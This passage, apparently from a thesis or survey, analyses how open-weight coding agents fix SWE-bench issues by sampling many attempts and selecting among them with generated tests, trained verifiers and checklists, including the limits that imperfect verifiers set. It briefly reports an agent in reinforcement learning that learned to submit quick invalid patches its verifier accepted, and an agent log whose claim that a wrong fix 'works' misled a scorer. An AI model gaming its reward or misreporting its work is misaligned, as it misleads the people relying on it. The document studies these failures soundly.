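The same team also tried an open-weight model, DeepSeek-V3, on a random 100 of the 500 issues. They gave it the files that Qwen and Claude had already picked out and had it write the tests and patches, then chose among the patches using only the test vote. In an appendix to the thesis, which also appears in the CodeMonkeys paper, Brown reports that DeepSeek-V3's best score was 39.72%, compared with Claude's 45.74% on the same issues. DeepSeek's service cost less than a tenth as much as Claude's.

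The fair comparison for DeepSeek-V3's 39.7% is Claude's 45.7% with the test vote on the same 100 issues. Comparing it with CodeMonkeys' 57.4% would be misleading because DeepSeek-V3 never ran the final selection and the 100 issues were harder than average. On the full set, Claude scored 53.0% with the test vote. The gap of six issues in 100 is small enough that another sample might show twice the difference or none.

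A user could make more than a hundred attempts with DeepSeek-V3 for the price of ten with Claude. DeepSeek-V3's coverage was still rising as the team added attempts, so some of the extra attempts would probably find new fixes. The team did not test whether a vote could identify those fixes among a hundred patches.

### Open-weight models that test their own patches

Later open-weight models give more direct evidence. In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 72-billion-parameter model to fix bugs and to write tests that reproduce them. The model follows fixed steps and does not choose its own tools, so it is less of an agent than the systems above. For each issue in SWE-bench Verified, it writes 40 patches and 40 tests, and the system discards any test that does not fail on the original code.

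Each remaining test goes into one of the project's test files, and the system runs the whole file with and without each patch. Each patch then gets the score

$$S = \frac{F_{\text{fixed}}}{F} + \frac{P_{\text{kept}}}{P}.$$

Here $F$ is the number of tests that fail on the original code, totaled over all these runs, and $P$ is the corresponding number that pass. $F_{\text{fixed}}$ counts the failing tests that pass after the patch, and $P_{\text{kept}}$ counts the passing tests that still pass. The first term rewards fixing the reported bug, and the second rewards not breaking anything else. CodeMonkeys had no equivalent of the second term because it ignored the project's existing tests.

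Kimi-Dev solved 48.0% of the issues with one patch and one test, and 60.4% with 40 of each. Using three patches and three tests solved more issues than a majority vote among 40 patches without tests. But 30 patches included a correct one for 73.8% of the issues, so selection among 40 failed to pick an available correct patch for at least 13% of the issues.

Meta's open-weight model CWM gained about as much. *CWM* (2025) reports 53.9% on SWE-bench Verified for a single attempt and 65.8% when 40 generated tests per issue helped to choose among several attempts. A majority vote that used no tests and counted only identical patches reached 58.4%, over a third of the gain, evidently because enough of the correct patches matched.

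### Sharing test results between attempts

Gokul, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *TEX*, extended the CodeMonkeys scaffold so that one attempt's results can improve another's patch, which the original doesn't allow. Four agents, all using the closed model Claude Sonnet 4, each write a test and a patch. The system runs every test on every patch, which gives 16 results. Each agent sees how its test did on all four patches and how its patch did on all four tests, then revises both. A test that rejects every patch is probably too strict, and a patch that fails most tests probably doesn't fix the bug.

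Sharing between agents helped most with writing tests. Gokul and colleagues measured this on SWT-Bench Verified, where a test counts as correct if it fails on the buggy code and passes with the gold patch. The agents' tests were correct 77.4% of the time before any sharing, 84.1% after one round and 84.4% after three. Excluding tests that missed the bug, then choosing the test that the most patches passed, raised this to 86.4%. Agents that wrote a test but no patch were correct 71.3% of the time, so working on the fix seems to help a model work out what to test.

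The gain in bug fixing was much smaller, from 57.8% to 59.8% over three rounds, which by Gokul and colleagues' count cost 12 times as much as a single agent. Four separate attempts, at a third of that cost, included a correct patch for 68.4% of the issues, compared with 67.9% after three rounds of sharing. Sharing made the average patch slightly better but did not widen the range of issues the agents could fix. Choosing well among the four original patches could therefore have fixed more issues for less money.

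The evidence that sharing itself caused the improvement in tests is weak. On 42 issues, agents that saw all the results ended at 66.7%, compared with 63.1% for agents that saw only their own and used the same amount of computation. The difference is one or two issues, and every figure comes from a single run. Gokul and colleagues also warn that the grid can't correct for a kind of bug that all the agents miss.

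### Reusing parts of earlier attempts

Ten attempts at one issue repeat much of the same work, such as opening the same files. *SWE-Replay* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) avoids some of this repetition by starting some attempts from the middle of earlier ones. The first attempt starts from scratch, and each later attempt has an even chance of starting from scratch or branching off an earlier one.

SWE-Replay first discards attempts whose patches break the project's existing tests, then looks for a place to branch in those that remain. It groups the steps in the remaining attempts by which files the agent had opened by then, and favours groups with few steps. Within a group, it favours steps where the model wrote more paragraphs of reasoning, on the assumption that these were the difficult decisions. It then restores the code to its state just before the chosen step and lets the agent continue differently.

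The only open-weight model in the experiments was Mistral's Devstral-Small-2. Ding and Zhang ran it in two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, with ten attempts per issue.

| Scaffold | Ten fresh attempts | With SWE-Replay | Cost per issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 62.2% | 63.2% | $1.53 → $1.36 |
| Live-SWE-agent | 63.2% | 65.0% | $1.54 → $1.36 |

These percentages count only the submitted patch, so a user could achieve them without the hidden tests. The savings are 11% and 12%. The gains are five and nine issues out of 500, small enough that they could be partly luck. The abstract's "up to 3.8%" is the relative gain of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed model, which rose from 58.0% to 60.2%. On two harder benchmarks, Devstral gained 0.24 points on SWE-Bench Pro and seven on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 issues in nine other programming languages.

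Ding and Zhang also give a theoretical argument for branching, but it supports a narrower conclusion than they draw. They assume that branching from a correct attempt always leads to another correct one, and that branching from a wrong attempt almost never does. If a fresh attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then until the first success each new attempt succeeds with probability of about $p/2$, because half of the attempts branch from failures. Under these assumptions, SWE-Replay would find a first correct patch more slowly than fresh attempts would, and then produce more copies of it. That would help a majority vote but reduce coverage.

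Branching from a failed attempt sometimes works. In one example, the issue pointed to `message.py`, and the fresh attempts kept editing that file. SWE-Replay branched towards `utils.py`, which contained the cause of the problem.

SWE-Replay does not use generated tests to choose the final patch because Ding and Zhang consider them a possible source of noise. It removes patches that break existing tests and takes a majority vote among the rest. This avoids relying on wrong generated tests, but *Multi-SWT-Bench* (2026) notes that a patch can pass all the existing tests without fixing the reported problem.

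### When the bug report is vague

A generated test checks the code against the model's reading of the bug report. If the report describes a crash, a test can show that the crash is gone. But if the report doesn't specify which date a calendar function should return, a test that expects 28 February relies on the model's guess. Ten such tests may agree only because the model made the same guess each time.

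Running generated tests on the original code catches some bad ones, but a test can fail there for a reason other than the reported one, as the survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) points out. *SWE-Doctor* (2026) tries to address this by listing the behaviours that the issue report asks for, writing a test for each, and revising each test until it fails for the intended reason. This makes the tests less likely to check invented requirements, but it can't supply requirements that are missing from the report.

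In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well generated tests separate correct patches from wrong ones. They collected 82,579 patches for 619 issues, classified them as correct or wrong using the official tests, and had coding agents write tests for each issue. GPT-5.6-sol's tests rejected 88.6% of the wrong patches on average but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. For tests written by the open-weight Kimi-K3, the figures were 80.2% and 40.6%. GPT-5.6-sol's tests both reproduced the bug and judged every patch correctly on 9.2% of issues, the highest share in the study. The issues were harder than usual because Lu and colleagues had removed those whose bugs the agents reproduced consistently.

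Such tests can still be useful. If two of ten patches were correct, about one correct patch and at most one wrong patch would pass GPT-5.6-sol's tests at the average rates. A patch that passed would then have at least an even chance of being correct, up from one in five. With Kimi-K3's tests, the chance would be about one in three. But often no correct patch would pass, which is a reason to count passes, as CodeMonkeys does, rather than reject every patch that fails a test.

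In one of the issues, the web server Caddy failed to start when a setting called `default_bind` listed several addresses. GPT-5.6-sol's test correctly failed on the original code and passed with the gold patch, but it accepted only 49.1% of the correct patches. Unlike the official tests, it did not check the order of the addresses, and it required an error when the setting was empty. The issue mentions neither the order nor the empty setting, so the disagreement is partly due to different assumptions, and a user with only the issue report could not tell which to follow.

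The person who reported the bug can often settle such a question, but more attempts cannot. *Asking What Matters* (2026) examined 112 underspecified issues from SWE-bench Verified to find out what an agent would need to ask. In 12% of them the steps to reproduce the bug were missing or unclear, and 15% depended on information from outside the report.

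## Trained verifiers for open coding agents, from SWE-Gym to SWE-World

A learned verifier can score a patch without running any code. It is trained on thousands of earlier attempts at other bugs, whereas tests written at run time depend on one model's reading of one bug report. To build a verifier, a team collects attempts at issues that already have tests, runs the tests to label each attempt a success or a failure, and trains a model to predict the label. On a new issue, the user submits the attempt that the model scores highest. Only the training stage needs tests, so the method can in principle handle a bug that has none.

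### An agent and a verifier from the same tasks

Labels used to be hard to get because running a project's tests requires a working copy of the project as it stood when someone reported the bug, with the right version of every library it uses. For *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) built such copies for 2,438 issues from 11 Python projects, none of which appear in SWE-bench. This took about 200 hours of manual work, and the disk images fill six terabytes.

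The SWE-Gym researchers first trained an agent by having Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B imitate 491 successful attempts by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This raised the model's single-attempt score on SWE-bench Verified from 7.0% to 20.6%.

The verifier started from the same Qwen model. Its training set contained 1,318 successful attempts and as many failures, some by the two closed models and some by the newly trained agent. The verifier reads the issue, every action the agent took and the output of every command, then answers yes or no. Its score is the probability it gives to "yes" as a share of the two:

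$$r = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}.$$

If the verifier gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, the attempt scores 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. This ratio ranks many attempts that would tie if they were scored with only a yes or no.

Submitting the highest-scoring of the 16 attempts per issue solved 32.0% of the issues. Coverage was 42.8%, so selecting with the verifier gave about half of the possible 22-point gain over a single attempt.

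Some of that gain was probably easy to get. When Pan and colleagues ran the agent once per issue at temperature 0, it repeated the same action three times in a row on 24% of the issues and finished without editing any code on 14%. A verifier can improve the score a good deal just by rejecting such attempts, which is much easier than distinguishing a correct patch from a subtly wrong one.

The verifier's performance depended heavily on which attempts it was trained on. A verifier trained only on attempts by GPT-4o and Claude levelled off at around 22%, barely above the result for a single attempt. One also trained on the agent's own attempts reached 27% with eight attempts to choose from. This suggests that a verifier needs training on the kinds of mistakes it will have to catch.

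### Combining a score with executed tests

*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduced a larger set of more than 8,100 tasks. The tasks were built from individual code changes instead of pull requests, and a model wrote the issue text and any missing tests. After training on 3,321 successful attempts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same Qwen model solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with one attempt at each.

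They then made 26 attempts per issue, which gave coverage of 64.4%, and compared two ways of choosing an attempt. One ran the project's existing tests and new tests written by a trained testing agent. The other used a 14-billion-parameter scoring model like the one Pan and colleagues used. Tests alone reached 43.7% and the scoring model alone 42.8%, and both stopped improving well before the 26th attempt. Combining the two methods reached 51.0%.

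The combination works because the two methods have different weaknesses. Tests often produce ties. On most issues, fewer than a fifth of the generated tests distinguished the top-ranked correct patch from the top-ranked wrong one. The scoring model rarely produces ties, but the agent's commentary can mislead it. On one issue from the mathematics library SymPy, it accepted a wrong patch and had given the most weight to the agent's closing remarks in the log, which included "Great! The fix works."

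Jain and colleagues also found that a scoring model did worse, at 37.6%, when given only the patch and not the log. They take this as further evidence that the model relies on commentary. But this is a weak reason to distrust the log, because the log also records the results of any tests the agent ran, which a careful human reviewer would use too.

The combined method first keeps only the patches with the highest model scores. It then discards any of these that do worse than the others on the existing tests. For each remaining patch, it counts how many generated tests the patch passes and adds the model's score. Because that score lies between 0 and 1, it can break a tie but never outweigh a test. For the calendar bug, suppose the correct patch A and patch C, which always falls back to the 28th, both pass three generated tests. If the model scores them 0.8 and 0.6, their totals are 3.8 and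 3.6, so the method picks A.

Adding the existing tests to the scoring model raised the result from 42.9% to 47.4%, and the generated tests then added another 3.6 points. A maintainer with a decent test suite can therefore get over half of the total improvement without generating any tests.

A team that included Jain and Singh released DeepSWE in July 2025. They changed the training method to reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour led to passing tests. They started from Qwen3-32B, a newer open-weight model, and used the R2E-Gym tasks. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepSWE's scores alongside those of other open agents, but gives no figure for coverage.

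| System | Base model | Attempts | Single attempt | Best@k | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 16 | 20.6% | 32.0% | 42.8% |
| R2E-Gym | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 26 | 34.4% | 51.0% | 64.4% |
| DeepSWE | Qwen3-32B | 16 | 42.2% | 59.0% | – |

### Predicting a test report

A scoring model of this kind has to express its judgement of a long log in a single word. The verifier in *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead writes a test report before giving a verdict.

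SWE-World was designed mainly to train agents without building a working copy of every project. An ordinary file system handles reading and editing, one model predicts what each command would print, and another, the verifier, predicts the results of the final tests. An agent based on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and trained this way solved 55.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified with one attempt at each.

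To train the verifier, the team ran real tests on finished attempts and kept 21,000 examples, half of them successes. The tests produced reports and verdicts but no reasoning, so a larger model, Qwen3-235B, wrote the reasoning. The team gave it the true result and told it to reason from the code as if the result were unknown. Another model then removed any reasoning that leaked the result.

The trained verifier works through what the patched code would do, writes down which tests would pass, and returns 1 if all of them would and 0 otherwise. It judges each of eight patches three times, and the patch with the highest average score is selected. The averaging may add little, because Sun and colleagues report a temperature of 0 for these runs, which should make the three verdicts nearly identical.

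Selecting among attempts with SWE-World's verifier raised the agent's score from 55.0% to 68.2%. On the same attempts, R2E-Gym's scoring model reached 59.4%, and a 32-billion-parameter verifier for the OpenHands scaffold, from Pan and colleagues' project, reached 59.6%. The score with R2E-Gym's model barely rose after the fifth attempt, while the score with SWE-World's verifier was still rising at the eighth.

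A written report will probably produce more accurate verdicts than a bare score. A single failing test makes a patch incorrect, so the model has to check many separate behaviours. If it answers immediately, it must check them all at once, but if it writes a report, it can take the tests in turn and use earlier conclusions in later ones. On a leap-year test for patch C, for example, it could work out that the patch returns 28 February, note that the test expects the 29th, and record a failure. Writing also keeps the model's output tied to the code, so the agent's optimistic summary has less influence.

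The experiments give stronger evidence that the reasoning helps than that the report does. Sun and colleagues trained two versions of the verifier on 4,000 examples each. Both wrote a report and a verdict, but only one reasoned first. The one that reasoned judged 71.2% of attempts correctly, compared with 57.8% for the other, which is not far above chance.

### A verifier that has the reference fix

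The comparison with the two earlier verifiers is unfair because SWE-World's verifier receives more information about the correct solution. Besides the issue and the candidate patch, it receives the reference fix, the code of the hidden tests, and a summary of the bug written by another model that had access to the fix and the tests. Its prompt includes an instruction to compare the candidate with the reference fix. The earlier verifiers receive only the issue, the agent's log and the patch.

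None of these extra inputs exist for a new bug, so a user could not reproduce the 68.2%. Someone who had the hidden tests could run them and get the full benefit of coverage. The figure is better understood as an estimate of coverage, made by imperfectly imitating the benchmark's grading, than as a best@8 score like those in the table above.

The extra inputs probably account for much of the SWE-World verifier's lead over earlier verifiers. GLM-4.7, a larger general-purpose model with no special training as a verifier, judged 76.8% of attempts correctly when given the same kind of information, compared with 75.4% for the trained 32-billion-parameter verifier. A fair comparison would either give the earlier verifiers the reference fix too or withhold it from SWE-World's.

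The model that predicts command output also receives the reference fix, so its predictions could give the agent hints. Any such help seems smaller than the harm from wrong predictions. MiniMax-M2.1, another open-weight model, solved 68.4% of the issues with real command output and 55.2% with output from the 32-billion-parameter predictor.

These inputs are reasonable in training, where every task comes with a fix and tests. Predicting test results lets a team train agents on projects that no longer install properly, and Sun and colleagues gathered about 16,600 tasks from 3,763 repositories this way. An agent trained on simulated attempts scored 52.2%, compared with 51.4% for one trained on the same number of real attempts.

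### Four open verifiers on 32 attempts

*From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of what a user can expect from selection. The team, at NVIDIA, trained agents of three sizes from Qwen2.5-Coder. The agents first imitated 300,000 attempts made without running any code, then 13,000 made with normal access to a working project. The team made 32 attempts per issue with each agent and tried four downloadable verifiers, all of which give a yes-or-no score. Two of the verifiers came from another open project, SWE-Lego.

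| Method of choosing | 7B agent | 14B agent | 32B agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt (average of 32) | 50.0% | 57.4% | 60.1% |
| OpenHands verifier, 32B | 52.9% | 62.0% | 63.8% |
| R2E-Gym verifier | 55.9% | 62.6% | 63.8% |
| SWE-Lego verifier, 8B | 57.9% | 60.6% | 64.6% |
| SWE-Lego verifier, 30B | 57.9% | 61.0% | 64.0% |
| Perfect verifier (coverage) | 76.0% | 78.4% | 79.8% |

Even with the best verifier, the success rate was 15 to 18 points below coverage, the share of issues that at least one attempt solved. On 76 of the 500 issues, the 32B agent produced at least one correct attempt but the verifier selected a wrong one. The gap widened with more attempts because coverage rose faster than the success rate with verifiers.

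No verifier was best for all three agents, so a user who has to pick one in advance may do worse than the highest figure in each column. SWE-Lego's 8B verifier did about as well as its 30B one. But in an experiment by Pan and colleagues with the Moatless Tools scaffold, results with a 7B verifier stopped improving after four attempts, while results with a 32B verifier were still improving at eight.

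The verifiers captured between 23% and 30% of the available gain, compared with about half in SWE-Gym. One likely reason is that these agents are much stronger than SWE-Gym's, so fewer of their failures are obvious, such as empty patches. Another likely reason is that the verifiers were trained on other agents' attempts, which Pan and colleagues had found to work poorly.

Coverage varies surprisingly little with the size of the agent. The 7B agent is ten points behind the 32B agent on a single attempt but less than four points behind on coverage, so with 32 attempts it finds a correct fix for nearly as many issues. The difficulty is picking out the correct fixes from the failed attempts. With the best verifier, 32 attempts by the 7B agent solved 57.9% of the issues, about the same as one attempt by the 14B agent. Someone whose computer can run the 14B model would do better to run it once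 than to run the 7B model 32 times.

### Checklists written for each issue

In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) replaced the single score with a checklist, or rubric. An agent explores the repository and lists the requirements for a good fix, each with a weight from 1 to 3. A second model then reads a patch and marks each requirement as met or not. The patch's score is the weight of the requirements it meets divided by the total weight.

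A checklist for the calendar bug might have three requirements: the crash is gone (weight 3), leap years give 29 February (weight 3), and the patch leaves unrelated functions alone (weight 1). Patch C meets the first and last requirements and scores 4/7, or 0.57. Patch A meets all three and scores 1. The maintainer can see from the checklist that patch C fails on leap years, which the score alone would not show.

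The team made 16 attempts per issue with Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, and withheld the hidden tests and reference fixes from every step of the selection. Picking an attempt at random solved 39.6% of the issues, picking with the checklists solved 54.2%, and a perfect verifier would have solved 65.6%. The checklists therefore captured over half of the possible gain over random selection, about twice the share that the trained verifiers captured for the SWE-HERO agents, though the attempts here came from a weaker agent.

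Much of the improvement came from strong closed models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the checklists and GPT-5 scored the patches against them. When GPT-5 judged the patches without a checklist, the selected patches already solved 50.2% of issues. In another comparison, Claude wrote a fix for every issue and GPT-5 picked the open model's patch that most resembled it, which solved 49.6%. A user with access to Claude could have submitted Claude's fix instead. The method becomes more interesting for local inference if open-weight models can write the checklists, and Raghavendra and colleagues report success in training smaller open models to do so.

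Checklists can also catch faults that tests miss. The team had GPT-5 review patches that passed the hidden tests but scored below 0.7. It classified 54% of the complaints as substantive, for example that a patch missed the root cause or failed to handle an unusual input. It classified the other 46% as redundant, too prescriptive or wrong, so a low score is a reason to review a patch rather than reject it.

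### Scores that have to mean the same thing everywhere

To choose the best of several patches, a verifier only has to score the correct one above the rest. *SWE-RM* (2025), which presents a verifier that runs no code, argues that this is too narrow a test of a verifier's quality. A verifier should also classify individual attempts accurately and be calibrated, so that about 80% of the attempts it scores at 0.8 are correct.

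Suppose a verifier gives a correct patch 0.95 and a wrong one 0.9. It ranks them correctly, but its scores are useless for deciding whether to submit anything when every patch is wrong. They also work poorly as a reward for reinforcement learning, because the agent would get almost as much reward for the wrong patch. Sun and colleagues had this problem when they trained an agent with the version of their verifier that did not reason. After about 20 training steps, the attempts became much shorter as the agent learned to submit quick, invalid patches that the verifier accepted.

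A verifier can also be used before an attempt is finished. *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a checklist-based model to compare possible next actions and drop the weak ones. This avoids running many attempts to completion and discarding most of them, but the verifier has to judge each action before its consequences are known.

### Better selection or a better agent

SWE-Master allows a comparison of the gains from selection and training. Song and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which solved 6.2% of SWE-bench Verified in one attempt. They trained it to imitate successful attempts by two stronger open-weight models, GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2, then applied reinforcement learning with real tests.

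| Stage of training | Single attempt | Selected from eight |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 57.8% | 70.2% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 61.4% | 70.8% |

Training added 55 points and selection added another nine. Coverage for the final agent was 76.2%, so selection appears to have captured nearly two-thirds of the available gain. But Song and colleagues used SWE-World's verifier, which has the test cases. Ludwig and colleagues trained a 32B agent from the same base model, with a similar single-attempt score, and the best of four ordinary verifiers added only 4.5 points with 32 attempts. Four or five points is therefore a more realistic estimate of what selection would add to SWE-Master's score on new bugs.

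This base model's single-attempt score has depended heavily on how it was trained. It was 20.6% after SWE-Gym's training, 34.4% after R2E-Gym's and 61.4% after SWE-Master's. With one attempt, SWE-Master's agent scores higher than R2E-Gym's does with the best of 26, and higher than the 42.8% that SWE-Gym's would have reached with 16 attempts and a perfect verifier. The scaffolds differ somewhat, but hardly enough to explain a threefold increase.

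The gains from reinforcement learning and selection also overlap. Reinforcement learning put the agent 3.6 points ahead on a single attempt but only 0.6 points (three issues) ahead after selection from eight attempts. It seems to have mainly made the agent more reliable on issues it could already solve some of the time, which selection also does.

Training, however, takes compute only once, after which anyone can download the improved model, while selection takes extra compute on every issue. An attempt by SWE-Master's final agent takes 111 turns on average and processes about 5.5 million input tokens, because the model processes the growing log again at each turn. Eight attempts process about 44 million, and the verifier's own input adds to that.

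## What happens when the verifier accepts wrong answers

A user who keeps making attempts until a patch passes the tests will usually get one, but that patch may be wrong in a way the tests failed to catch. More attempts don't make the tests stricter, so an imperfect verifier limits how often the submitted answer is right, even if attempts are free.

### Sampling until the tests pass

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this limit on two sets of short Python exercises, HumanEval (the 164 problems on which Chen and colleagues tested Codex) and MBPP (a set of simple programming tasks). Each problem comes with a few tests, and other researchers later wrote much fuller ones, called HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the verifier and the fuller tests to decide which programs were really correct.

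For each model, they collected at least 200 programs per problem on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. They then calculated what share of the programs that passed the original tests also passed the fuller tests. This share is the accuracy a user could expect with unlimited attempts, because nearly every problem eventually yields a program that passes the original tests, and the user can't use those tests to choose among the programs that pass.

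This share was lower for weaker models. For some models it was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so no number of attempts would let them match one attempt by GPT-4o if only the original tests were used to choose an answer.

A typical false positive came from CodeGen-6B, a small open-weight model. The task was to return the positive numbers in a list, but its program also converted each one to an integer. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so the program passed.

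Much of the effect came from problems whose tests were poor. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval problems that Stroebl and colleagues analysed, and 128 of the 321 from MBPP, more than a tenth of the passing programs were wrong. The limit therefore depends on the tests as much as on the model. A user could also do better by choosing among the passing programs, for example by ranking them with a learned verifier, as Jain and colleagues did. However, these tests were written by people and did not reject correct programs, whereas tests written by a model both accept wrong programs and reject correct ones.

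### When a wrong answer costs something

Under coverage and best-of-n, a wrong answer counts as no worse than no answer, but a patch with a hidden bug can be much worse for a maintainer than no patch. Stroebl and colleagues therefore gave each model one point for a correct program and no points if nothing passed, and deducted between zero and eight points for a wrong program that passed. They reused the 200 programs per HumanEval problem and shuffled the order 1,000 times.

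With a penalty of four points for a wrong answer, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models, even though attempts were treated as free. Across the experiments, the best number was often below ten, and with a large enough penalty it was zero. For Code Llama, however, errors increased only slowly with the number of attempts, so many more attempts were worthwhile when the penalty was small. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain this difference between models.

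It may seem odd that later attempts are riskier, since each one starts from scratch. On any single problem, the tenth program is no worse than the first. What changes is the mix of problems still unsolved. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on Llama 3.1 8B's results. In it, 58% of problems are easy and the model solves them on 87% of attempts, while the other 42% are hard and it solves them on 13%. The tests accept every correct program and reject three-quarters of the wrong ones. These values give the following results:

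| First program to pass | Chance that the problem is hard, before this attempt | Chance that the passing program is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt 1 | 42% | 16% |
| Attempt 2 | 83% | 42% |
| Attempt 3 | 97% | 58% |

By the third attempt almost no easy problems remain, and a passing program is more likely wrong than right. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the user should stop after two attempts. If the harm is more than about five times the benefit, even the first attempt isn't worth making.

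### A formula for the limit

Iyengar derived an exact formula for the chance of submitting a correct answer. Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt is correct, $\tau$ the chance that the verifier accepts a correct answer, and $f$ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The chance that an attempt is correct and accepted is then $a = \tau p$, and the chance that it is accepted, whether or not it is correct, is $s = a + f(1-p)$.

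Suppose the user submits the first answer that the verifier accepts. For this to be a correct answer from attempt $j$, the verifier must reject the first $j-1$ answers and attempt $j$ must be both correct and accepted, which has probability $(1-s)^{j-1}a$. Adding these probabilities over $N$ attempts gives

$$S_N = \sum_{j=1}^{N} a(1-s)^{j-1} = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

Choosing at random among the accepted answers gives the same result, because the order of the attempts is unrelated to which ones are correct. The part in brackets is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer, and it approaches 1 as $N$ grows. The fraction $a/s$ is the chance that an accepted answer is correct. It doesn't depend on $N$, so it is the limit.

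If a model is right on 10% of attempts, and its verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, then $a = 0.09$, $s = 0.09 + 0.045 = 0.135$, and the limit is $a/s = 2/3$.

| Attempts | Coverage | Submits a correct answer | Submits a wrong answer | Submits nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 4.5% | 86.5% |
| 5 | 41% | 34% | 17% | 48% |
| 10 | 65% | 51% | 26% | 23% |
| 20 | 88% | 63% | 32% | 6% |
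| 50 | 99.5% | 67% | 33% | 0.1% |

Increasing the number of attempts from 20 to 50 raises coverage by almost 12 points but success by less than four. With a single attempt, the verifier slightly lowers success, because it rejects a tenth of the correct answers and there is no other attempt to choose from.

If $f$ is zero, then $a = s$ and success approaches 100% as long as the verifier accepts some correct answers. Rejecting the others only means that the user needs more attempts, whereas accepting wrong answers lowers the limit that success approaches. In the example, halving $f$ to 2.5% raises the limit from 67% to 80%.

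The limit also falls steeply as tasks get harder. With the same verifier and a model that is right on 1% of attempts, the limit is only 15%. Raising it back to two-thirds would require a verifier that accepts fewer than one wrong answer in 200. Repeated sampling is most promising for tasks that a model rarely solves, and those tasks need the most accurate verifier.

The tests that agents write today are much less accurate than the verifier in the example. In the study by Lu and colleagues, tests by the open-weight models GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash accepted between 45% and 54% of correct patches and between 15% and 19% of wrong ones. With $\tau = 0.5$ and $f = 0.17$, a model that is right on 10% of attempts could never get above about 25%, while one that is right half the time could reach 75%. These figures are rough because they apply average error rates to a single task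 and the study used issues with hard-to-reproduce bugs. They also assume that a patch must pass every test, whereas CodeMonkeys counts how many tests each patch passes.

The formula assumes that attempts at a given task are independent. If a model keeps producing near-copies of one wrong answer, the formula can be inaccurate, especially for large $N$.

### Stronger models make mistakes that are harder to catch

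Iyengar also reanalysed the programs that Stroebl and colleagues had used and found that stronger models' wrong programs pass the original HumanEval tests more often. The share of wrong programs that pass rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open-weight chatbot, to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication, but Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, which falls as models get stronger.

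A strong model's wrong programs can be more likely to pass the verifier than a weak model's, even when a smaller share of its passing programs are wrong. Suppose a weak model writes 10 correct programs and 90 wrong ones, and 3 of the wrong ones pass. A strong model writes 85 correct programs and 15 wrong ones, and 5 of the wrong ones pass. The strong model's wrong programs are ten times as likely to pass, probably because they fail on a rare input rather than in an obvious way. Yet 23% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 6% of the strong model's.

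Someone who switches to a better model can't assume that the old verifier's error rate still applies. Adjusting the acceptance threshold can correct for this when the verifier is a reward model, which scores answers, but a test that only passes or fails answers has no threshold to adjust. Iyengar used 19 reward models to compare two Llama 3.1 models on mathematics problems. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often than the smaller model's. After Iyengar reset the thresholds so that 90% of each model's correct answers passed, only nine did, which is what chance would produce.

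### Submitting the answer with the highest score

Many systems submit the highest-scoring attempt rather than any attempt that passes. As the number of attempts grows, the winning score rises toward the top of the verifier's scale, so the success rate approaches the share of correct answers among those with the highest scores.

This can make extra attempts harmful. Suppose a scoring model gives three possible scores, and a model's attempts fall into them as follows:

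| Score | Correct attempts | Wrong attempts |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1% | 2% |
| Medium | 8% | 4% |
| Low | 1% | 84% |

Two-thirds of the answers with a medium score are correct. But a few wrong answers are convincing enough to get a high score, and they outnumber the correct answers that do. With ten attempts, the top-scoring answer usually has a medium score, and the user gets a correct answer 45% of the time. Success peaks at about 49% near 20 attempts. With 100 attempts, at least one answer almost always gets a high score, and success falls to 35%.

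In practice, scoring models can be more or less reliable at the top of their range than elsewhere. On the SWE-bench attempts that Jain and colleagues released, Iyengar found that submitting the top-scoring patch beat every fixed threshold, by 4.4 points with 16 attempts. Iyengar also tested Weaver, which combines the scores of many weaker verifiers. On MATH-500, which contains competition mathematics problems, the answer with the highest Weaver score was correct 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for answers selected by model judges. On GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions, it was correct about 43% of the time, worse than with a single judge.

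### Votes and reward models on MATH

The gap between coverage and selection accuracy was especially wide when Brown and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH. Coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.44% at 10,000, while the best result from voting or a reward model rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. All the selection methods levelled off at about 100 attempts.

A majority vote was bound to miss the rare correct answers. The reward model's failure is more informative because it could in principle have picked them out. It either scored some of the thousands of wrong answers higher than the correct ones, or scored the correct ones no higher than the rest.

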